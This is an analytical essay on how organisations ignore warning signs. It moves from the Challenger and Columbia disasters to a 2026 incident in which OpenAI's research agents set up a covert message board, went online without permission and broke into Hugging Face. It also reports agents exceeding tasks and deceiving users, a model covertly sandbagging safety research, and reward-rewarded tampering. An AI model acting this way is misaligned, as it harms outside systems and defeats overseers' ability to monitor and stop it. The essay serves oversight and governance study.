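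Surviving a fault is only weak evidence that the fault is harmless. Suppose engineers think a damaged seal carries either a 1% or a 10% chance of losing the crew on each flight, and consider the two equally likely. Their average estimate is 5.5%. After seven flights with damaged seals return safely, the 1% figure is about twice as likely as the 10% figure (0.99⁷ / 0.9⁷ ≈ 1.95), and the average estimate for the next such flight falls only to about 4%.

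On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers from NASA and Thiokol held a teleconference because the forecast was for a freezing night. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch, which had produced some of the worst seal damage. NASA managers objected that a much warmer launch had also damaged a seal, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers talked privately for about half an hour, during which one of them told the head of engineering to think like a manager. The company then recommended launching. NASA's most senior launch managers never heard about the engineers' objection.

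Thiokol's engineers had a stronger case against launching Challenger than they presented. They compared only the launches that had damaged the seals, but the launches without damage were also evidence about the effect of temperature. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier launches. All four launches with joints below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 250. Engineers normally had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly, but on the evening before the launch Thiokol's engineers found that they had to prove it was unsafe.

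Not everyone at Thiokol had come to see the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who argued against launching, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a seal failure could cost lives. Vaughan's account explains why the organisation kept flying better than it explains what each person believed. It also rests on an in-depth study of one disaster, and many organisations probably tolerate growing faults for years without a disaster.

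### Columbia

In February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. NASA's original requirements allowed no debris to hit the shuttle, but the tank had shed foam on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures, and managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters, and NASA launched again before dealing with the cause.

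While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in August 2003 that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger disaster, and that engineers once again had to prove that a situation was unsafe. Vaughan worked with the board on this part of its report, so its conclusion isn't independent support for her theory. But the facts about the foam don't depend on her work, and they show that an organisation can again come to accept a fault, even after losing a crew this way and reorganising its safety offices in response.

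### Near misses that look like successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people judge a near-miss like a success. Students, NASA staff and contractors read about a fictional manager who, short of time, had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw in an unmanned spacecraft. The manager's decisions were always the same, but each participant read one of three endings. In the first, the mission succeeded. In the second, the flaw caused a fault that stopped the spacecraft from sending back its data. In the third, the same fault occurred, but the data got through because the sun happened to be in a helpful position. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

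In another experiment, participants operating a simulated Mars rover learned that a severe sandstorm was almost certain. Driving through it carried a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half the participants also heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75% of this group drove on, compared with 13% of the others. Some of the difference could be reasonable, since a rover that survives several storms may be sturdier than its specification. But both groups gave the risk as 40%, so the rover's past luck seems to have made people more comfortable with the same risk.

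In 2011 Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen reported a partial remedy. Participants who were told they would have to justify their ratings of the spacecraft manager to senior management judged the lucky manager as harshly as the one who failed. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more precautions when the description of a near miss emphasised how close the disaster had come than when it emphasised that no disaster had happened. No real launch or career was at stake in these exercises, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in a real company.

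### OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The table lists the decisions that OpenAI's staff made.

| Date (2026) | What staff knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Nothing that OpenAI has described |
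| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An outage led responders to a serious compromise of an internal service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter controls |
| 7 July | The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
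| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing | Nothing, while the agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to connect the agents to the attack | Stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

The late-May team saw the unwanted behaviour more than six weeks before the attack, and the June responders saw it two weeks before. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

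Escalation was the weak point. The people on call knew by 27 June that agents were using a message board, but eight days later the leaders handling the outage still did not. The leaders therefore set out to repair a damaged service and had no reason to ask why separate agents were cooperating. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board, but by 8 July the agents had made a new one.

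It is unclear how far this was normalisation of deviance. OpenAI's account doesn't show that the June responders knew about the May observation, so they may not have been reassured by the earlier lack of harm. The restart on 7 July fits the pattern better. Staff had found and fixed a specific fault, no outsider had been harmed as far as they knew, and the evaluations resumed two days after the service went offline. Staff had treated the episode as a software security fault, but it was also an alignment failure. OpenAI later acknowledged in its technical report that behaviour like this doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents.

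AI developers also face a danger that NASA did not, because a model in training, unlike a rubber seal, can learn from a trick that works. OpenAI found that some of its models had been rewarded for tampering with their surroundings when the proper tools failed, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the main model in the attack. When staff let a small violation pass during training, the model may become more likely to commit a larger one.

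### What OpenAI concluded and changed

OpenAI accepted slightly more blame in its shorter account than in its technical report. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter account, it wrote "should have", and added that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. The second wording is more candid, because with it OpenAI accepts that staff had enough information at the time to justify acting.

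OpenAI's main procedural change is a time limit. When its monitors flag concerning activity, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

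That allows up to an hour between a flag and a pause. In July the agents took less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines, so a pause within an hour could have prevented much of the damage.

Responders confirmed the activity behind the alert, but the new rule would have called for a pause on 27 June only if OpenAI had rated the alert among the most severe. If the rating had been lower, on-call staff could still have let the evaluation run, as they did. The rule therefore shifts part of the judgement from whether to stop to how severe an alert is, and OpenAI was still developing its severity levels when it published the report.

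OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is an encouraging result for detection, although the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. But staff already had two weeks' warning from the June alert, and an earlier page helps only if the person who receives it stops the work.

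OpenAI has not answered the questions that would be most useful to other organisations: what the late-May team did with its observation, why on-call staff thought the evaluation could continue, and who approved the restart on 7 July. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the technical report contains none of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the processes that had shaped its response.

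METR's outside investigation can't fill this gap because it focused on the agents' behaviour. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Under its proposal, researchers could interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the models themselves. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

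### Pressure to finish the tests

The New York Times reported in September, after reviewing the emails, that two employees had warned OpenAI's top executives about poor monitoring of the newest models during testing months before the attack. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), The Straits Times' republication of the story. The employees said the company added no further safeguards afterwards.

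OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, according to 杨 (2026) in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. He also said that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve faster.

These emails are better evidence than most accounts of ignored warnings, because the employees wrote them before anyone knew the outcome. The employees were also right on the main point. OpenAI later confirmed that its monitors of written reasoning had not been running on the evaluations involved in the attack. Still, as with the testers' unease about GPT-4o, the executives' reply is hard to judge without knowing how many similar warnings had proved groundless.

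The emails also link the testing schedule to the release schedule. At NASA, the pressure to launch fell on the people deciding whether to launch, while at OpenAI it fell on people testing models weeks or months earlier, when stopping would have been much less disruptive.

### What an internal failure says about a release

OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so no launch review would have examined it. The incident therefore doesn't show that the company would knowingly release a model with a serious alignment failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to customers, played a smaller part, but it was running without its usual safeguards. OpenAI found that using the instructions and software of its public products could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation by a factor of more than 100.

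The incident provides some evidence about the steps that internal testing and release share. In both, a specialist's observation has to reach someone who can stop the work, and in June and July it did not. Stopping an evaluation is also far less disruptive than cancelling a launch, so a company that hesitates to do the first may hesitate more to do the second. However, senior staff give more attention to a launch than to a Saturday alert like the one on 27 June.

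OpenAI's later behaviour is more reassuring. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. That day, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported experts' argument that OpenAI's own policy might already have required a pause in development. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and delayed Astra. These decisions show that OpenAI can stop after a public disaster, but they are weaker evidence about what it would do after a private warning.

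Outsiders also have fewer rights to information about internal failures. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty begins only when a model goes on the market. The duty may therefore not cover the research model.

### A pooled record of incidents

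A single company sees too few incidents to recognise every pattern, and its staff may have become used to the incidents they do see. METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. OpenAI's internal team noticed the message board the same month.

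The report came with a catalogue of cases in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Shared privately by companies in the assessment | 2 |

In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught every case if companies had applied it.

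The catalogue can't be used to rank companies. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public incidents because its system cards describe them in detail, and METR says it can't rule out much worse cases that companies kept to themselves or never noticed. Companies privately reported only two of the 44 incidents, which suggests that the catalogue depends heavily on METR's own findings and on what companies choose to publish. NASA's aviation reporting system, by contrast, gets its reports directly from the people involved.

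METR's scores cover what the agent did but not how the company responded. They would be more useful for predicting the next missed failure if they included when someone first noticed the behaviour, when a person with authority heard about it, and when the activity stopped. After the Hugging Face attack, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Outsiders could compare the companies' responses as well as the failures if they had those three dates for each company.

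### Signs of a good response

An outsider can look for a named owner, a time limit, a default to pause, and a written reason for continuing. The table applies these four criteria to the eve of the Challenger launch and to OpenAI before and after the attack.

| Sign | Challenger, 27 January 1986 | OpenAI, 27 June 2026 | OpenAI's plans, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Senior launch managers, who did not hear the objection | On-call staff gave advice, but OpenAI has not said who owned the decision | To define who can pause work and who approves a restart |
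| Time limit | The launch was due the next morning | None disclosed | 30 minutes after a page |
| Default to pause | No: engineers had to prove danger | No: the evaluation continued | Yes, for the most severe alerts |
| Written reason for continuing | Yes, signed by a Thiokol manager | None disclosed | None mentioned |

A named owner is a person or role with the authority to stop the work, and everyone on call should know who it is. Employees told the New York Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, but that doesn't show who could have stopped an evaluation on a Saturday. OpenAI has also moved some responsibility away from a single team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* accepts that this puts risk analysts closer to the engineers, but argues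 that the old structure at least let people identify afterwards which team had owned the decision.

Whether a time limit helps depends on what happens by default when time runs out. At NASA the deadline made things worse, because the launch would go ahead unless someone produced a convincing objection before morning. Under OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, running out of time leads to a pause.

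The argument for pausing by default is that an unnecessary pause wastes much less time than continuing with a real problem. If a pause loses one day of testing and continuing with a real problem leads to 100 days of repairs and delay, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the problem is real exceeds 1 in 100. On-call staff who pause only when they think a problem is more likely than not will therefore continue far too often. Pausing by default does waste a lot of time if alerts are frequent and mostly false.

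Writing down the reason for continuing takes the least effort of the four, and it is the one missing from OpenAI's published plans. But a written reason may not prevent a bad decision. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol faxed NASA a signed page acknowledging that the seals would be colder than on any earlier flight and recommending the launch anyway. The manager who signed it was writing for a customer who wanted to fly. In the spacecraft experiment, people became stricter when they expected to answer to their own senior management, so the reason should probably go to someone with no stake in the schedule. If someone had written a paragraph on 27 June and sent it to the leaders responsible for incidents, they would have learned about the message board ten days before the evaluations restarted.

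## Who has the authority to stop a release

OpenAI has not said who could have stopped the cybersecurity evaluation that continued after the alert of 27 June 2026. Under its published release rules, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision on each launch that the *Preparedness Framework* covers. The board can reverse that decision, but the staff who review the model's test results can only advise.

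### Advice, veto and final decision

An adviser can recommend delaying a launch, but the person in charge can ignore the recommendation. Someone with a veto can stop a launch but can't order one. The final decision-maker can do either. A head of safety might have any of these powers, so an outsider can't tell much from the job title.

Suppose a safety lead and a chief executive each recognise 60% of bad releases and judge independently. If the safety lead only advises, and the chief executive never stops a release without that advice, the company stops a bad release only when both recognise it, which is 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). If each has a veto, the company stops 84% of bad releases (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). Vetoes also delay more good releases. If each person objects to 10% of good releases, the company delays 1% of them when the safety lead only advises and 19% when both have a veto. The real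 differences would be smaller, because the two people would rely on much of the same evidence.

A company can reasonably worry that safety staff with a veto would use it too readily, since they don't have to explain poor quarterly results to investors. But the chief executive does have to explain them, which creates an incentive to approve releases that should be stopped.

### Who decides at each company

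The table compares the rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, who draft a risk report | Unspecified | Research or product teams, with other reviewers as needed |
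| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Who can overrule | The board | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks | Unspecified | The board oversees compliance, with no specific power over launches |
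| What the company records | The group's decision and reasoning | The risk report and internal feedback on it | A risk assessment, plus a safety case for the most dangerous capabilities | A published report with the reasons for release |
| If a rival moves first | May relax safeguards, under three conditions | May go ahead, with the approval described above | May count rivals' weaker safeguards when judging misuse | No clause in its governance rules |

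OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". A member who objects to a popular launch could therefore lose the position within a year, a pressure similar to that on Boeing's authorised representatives. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the framework did not identify the members. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. Under the framework, employees can now request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

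OpenAI's board has gained more formal power since then. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure in return for concessions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it. Directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety decisions, a concession that the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important. But when the Associated Press asked the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, whether it had ever halted a release, he declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

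At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves both relevant launches and the risk report, a power close to a veto. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't cover what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The two executives tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about their decision after making it. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each model.

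Meta's rules are ambiguous on a similar point. One passage says that either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a launch, but another says that the Chief AI Officer must approve it. The director doesn't clearly have a veto under either reading, because the Chief AI Officer could approve a model that the director had refused.

Google DeepMind's rules are the hardest to check. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, points out that the framework does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. If Google released a deceptive model, an outsider wouldn't know whom to ask why.

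xAI's framework of August 2025 dealt more with numbers than with people. In it, xAI (2025) described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", and said that it intended to name a risk owner for each main area, such as loss of control. A risk owner who can't stop a launch is only an adviser. The company has revised the framework since then, most recently in June 2026, when xAI (2026) described it as an approach to reducing significant risks from developing and releasing its models.

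### Who has to prove what

In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied for US approval of thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany. The law then let Merrell start selling after 60 days unless the US drug regulator objected. The regulator's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had no proof that the drug was dangerous, but she repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the clock, and asked for better evidence of safety. By late 1961 doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell never got approval. If Kelsey had needed to prove harm, she would have had to approve the drug. Letting a reviewer block a drug without proof of harm also delays good drugs, so it saves lives overall only if it prevents more harm than the delays cause.

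The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose a company will accept a model that deceives users in at most 1 task in 1,000, and testers see no deception in 300 tasks. If the company requires proof of danger to stop a release, it will release the model. But a model that deceives users in 1 task in 200, five times the limit, would still get through 300 tasks without a deception about 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰). Testers would need about 3,000 tasks without deception to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, so a company that requires proof of safety would hold the model back. Even 3,000 tasks would not be enough if the model behaved better because it recognised the test.

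At OpenAI, the burden of proof depends on how capable the model is judged to be. If a model stays below set scores on automated evaluations, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action, so anyone who still thinks the model is dangerous has to find evidence. Once OpenAI decides that a model has a "High" capability, such as giving a novice meaningful help to make a known biological weapon, the group has to be confident in the safeguards before it recommends release. Google DeepMind likewise treats a model that reaches none of its capability levels as acceptable. The most important judgement is therefore often whether the model has reached a capability threshold.

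OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. The framework gives examples of OpenAI treating a model as over a threshold because the company could not rule this out. This is good practice, but OpenAI presents it as something it has done out of caution and does not promise to do it every time. By contrast, the testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update in effect had to prove that going ahead was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers did before the Challenger launch.

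### Whether deception can block a release

The *Preparedness Framework* focuses on severe harm, which by its definition means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three categories of dangerous capability, and deception isn't one of them. Deception matters mainly when a model has a High capability in one of those categories and OpenAI has to argue that the model would not cause severe harm on its own. OpenAI could argue, for example, that the model shows very few signs of deception or scheming, that monitors would catch harmful actions, or that the model lacks the access it would need. A model that lies to customers about whether it has finished their work could therefore pass.

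The framework also lists sandbagging, defined as deliberate underperformance on safety or capability evaluations, as a research area. GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research, so even that definition does not cover it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats deception more directly as a reason to stop a release. It has three tiers for loss of control, based on a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive and its potential for unauthorised action. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its reasoning. OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The company must also record why it considers a risk acceptable and what could invalidate that justification. But apart from self-improvement, these tiers are still "exploratory", and they concern risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion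 in damage. According to OpenAI (2026), the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach.

The other companies' rules have similar gaps:

- **Google DeepMind** assesses misalignment once a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This assessment can block a release or a high-risk internal deployment. A model that lied clumsily to customers might never reach the threshold, and the GovAI researcher notes that it isn't clear which evaluations Google would use.
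- **Anthropic** has a threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, but the harm it concerns is sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.
- **Meta** must disclose undesirable behaviour that training has encouraged, such as scheming or reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. It has also promised to test models against a published description of how they should behave, including how honest they should be. These are duties to disclose, and they don't by themselves stop a launch.

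xAI's August 2025 framework did include a numerical limit on dishonesty. The company would accept a model that lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The test is more relevant to everyday lying, but the limit was very weak, because a model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would have met it.

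These procedures can also miss a failure because they are usually triggered by a rise in capability. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. But an update can make a model more flattering or less honest without making it much more capable. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, released ten days after OpenAI published its current framework, probably did this.

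A company can still choose to block a release because of an alignment failure. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a possible reason to stop a launch, and it later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Discretion lets a company act on failures that nobody anticipated. But if a company's framework has no rule about deception, outsiders can't show that the company broke its rules by releasing a deceptive model.

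### When a rival releases first

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. Fortune (2025) described the change more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It also reported that the changes to the framework split safety experts.

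Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The original policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. As recently as December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted Anthropic among eight companies, out of twelve, with conditions for halting development.

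Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research: if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither case covers a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to release would be greatest. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

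In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and cited the change. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. The critics have a good case that a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive. In Anthropic's defence, leaving in place a promise it no longer expected to fulfil would have misled people who relied on it.

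Anthropic's argument about rivals also applies better to some risks than to others. If a competitor already sells a model that helps people make weapons, criminals can use that one, and holding back Anthropic's model protects fewer people. But if Anthropic holds back a model that deceives customers, those customers benefit whatever the competitor does, unless they switch to a worse model. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference, since it lists rivals' weaker safeguards as a consideration for misuse but not for misalignment safeguards.

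Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report when the argument about rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This gives the Trust a veto. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two executives whose decision the Trust would check, makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy and so may also decide whether the veto applies.

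The Trust's other main power, which works more slowly, is to elect a majority of the board, according to Fortune's account of Anthropic's 26 October 2026 filing to go public. Fortune also reports that trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, so public shareholders will find it hard to force an early release. The Trust could choose directors who would replace a reckless chief executive, but this might take months, while a launch can go ahead in a day. The Trust's power has no end date, though the company's rules allow for amendments. There is no public case of the Trust delaying a launch.

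### Authority on paper and in practice

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

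OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't enforce the decision. They had told staff little about their reasons. The dismissal also put in doubt a planned share sale, valuing the company at about $86 billion, from which many employees stood to make money.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman is only indirect evidence about whether a board can stop a release. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal, although Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Staff might also accept a month's delay to a model much more readily than the loss of a popular chief executive. Still, a board that has had to reinstate a chief executive it dismissed may be slower to challenge management again.

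People with a veto can't use it if nobody tells them about the decision. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases, but Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025) that OpenAI's independent directors heard about this only because an employee stopped one of them after a six-hour board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. By Hagey's account, Altman had also told the directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. The companies could have made the veto harder to bypass by requiring the joint board's electronic approval before anyone could connect a new model to a public product.

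A reorganisation can also change who has influence without changing the written rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI did not dispute that it had divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams.

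There is a good argument for embedding safety work in product teams. Engineers know their system best and can fix a fault without waiting for another department to read a report. With a central team, colleagues can file warnings and then forget them. The risk of embedding is that safety staff answer to a manager with a launch date. Dividing the work by subject may also leave some failures without an owner, such as a model that lies about its work, which doesn't clearly belong to biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement.

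OpenAI could place safety staff in product teams and still keep most of the benefits if someone outside those teams decided their pay and promotion. The new arrangement may already work this way if OpenAI's research leaders really answer to Jain and not to product managers. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cybersecurity capabilities had reached the company's critical threshold, so the company could still hold a model back. It has not said who decided to slow the work.

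### Independent authority in other industries

After the Columbia disaster, investigators recommended that NASA move control of technical requirements from the managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget to a separate engineering authority. This authority would be funded by headquarters and decide on every waiver. NASA set one up and soon reorganised it into the system of technical authorities it uses today. If a technical authority and a programme manager disagree, the dispute moves up both chains of command and can reach NASA's administrator.

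In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because parts of its fuel tank might still shed foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter in the International Space Station until a rescue. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing but did not appeal, because they accepted that the crew would be able to shelter there. Discovery returned safely.

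The people with doubts about Discovery could explain them to Griffin, who made the decision, whereas Thiokol's engineers could not reach the person deciding on the Challenger launch. But Griffin also had to finish building the space station before the shuttles retired, so the person making the final decision was still responsible for meeting a schedule.

We can't tell from the safety record whether the reform worked. The shuttle lost two crews in its first 113 missions and none in the 22 it flew after Columbia. At the old rate, the chance of 22 safe missions in a row would have been about 68% ((111/113)²² ≈ 0.68). NASA also changed the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles for damage in orbit, so even a much longer record would not have isolated the effect of independent authority.

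Other industries give everyone on site the power to stop work. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had this power in April 2010, when a pressure test showed that the well was not sealed. The crew explained the result away and continued, and the explosion that followed killed 11 people. The power to stop work was of little use because the crew did not recognise the danger. US regulators later required offshore operators to give all workers this power and to make clear who has ultimate authority on each rig.

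People are more likely to stop work if stoppages are routine and cause little disruption. In Toyota's car plants, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them can't fix the fault before the car reaches the end of the work station. An AI company could similarly let any tester pause a rollout for a day, after which a named executive would have to give a written reason for resuming it.

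There is little evidence that stop-work rules prevent accidents, partly because companies usually introduce them together with training and other reforms. The evidence for AI releases is even more limited. None of the four frameworks in the table requires the company to publish how often safety staff advised against a launch or how often executives took that advice. Anthropic has promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the review will not assess outcomes.

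## What current ratings and disclosures measure

AI companies don't publish how often executives overrule their safety staff, so outside raters work mainly from policies, system cards, press reports and questionnaires. Two public assessments cover culture as well as formal rules. One grades each company's overall conduct, and the other scores only its frontier safety framework.

### The AI Safety Index

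The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies. The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, gathered evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The Institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

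| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | 0.0 |
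| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0.5 |

The numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades, because the Institute printed OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

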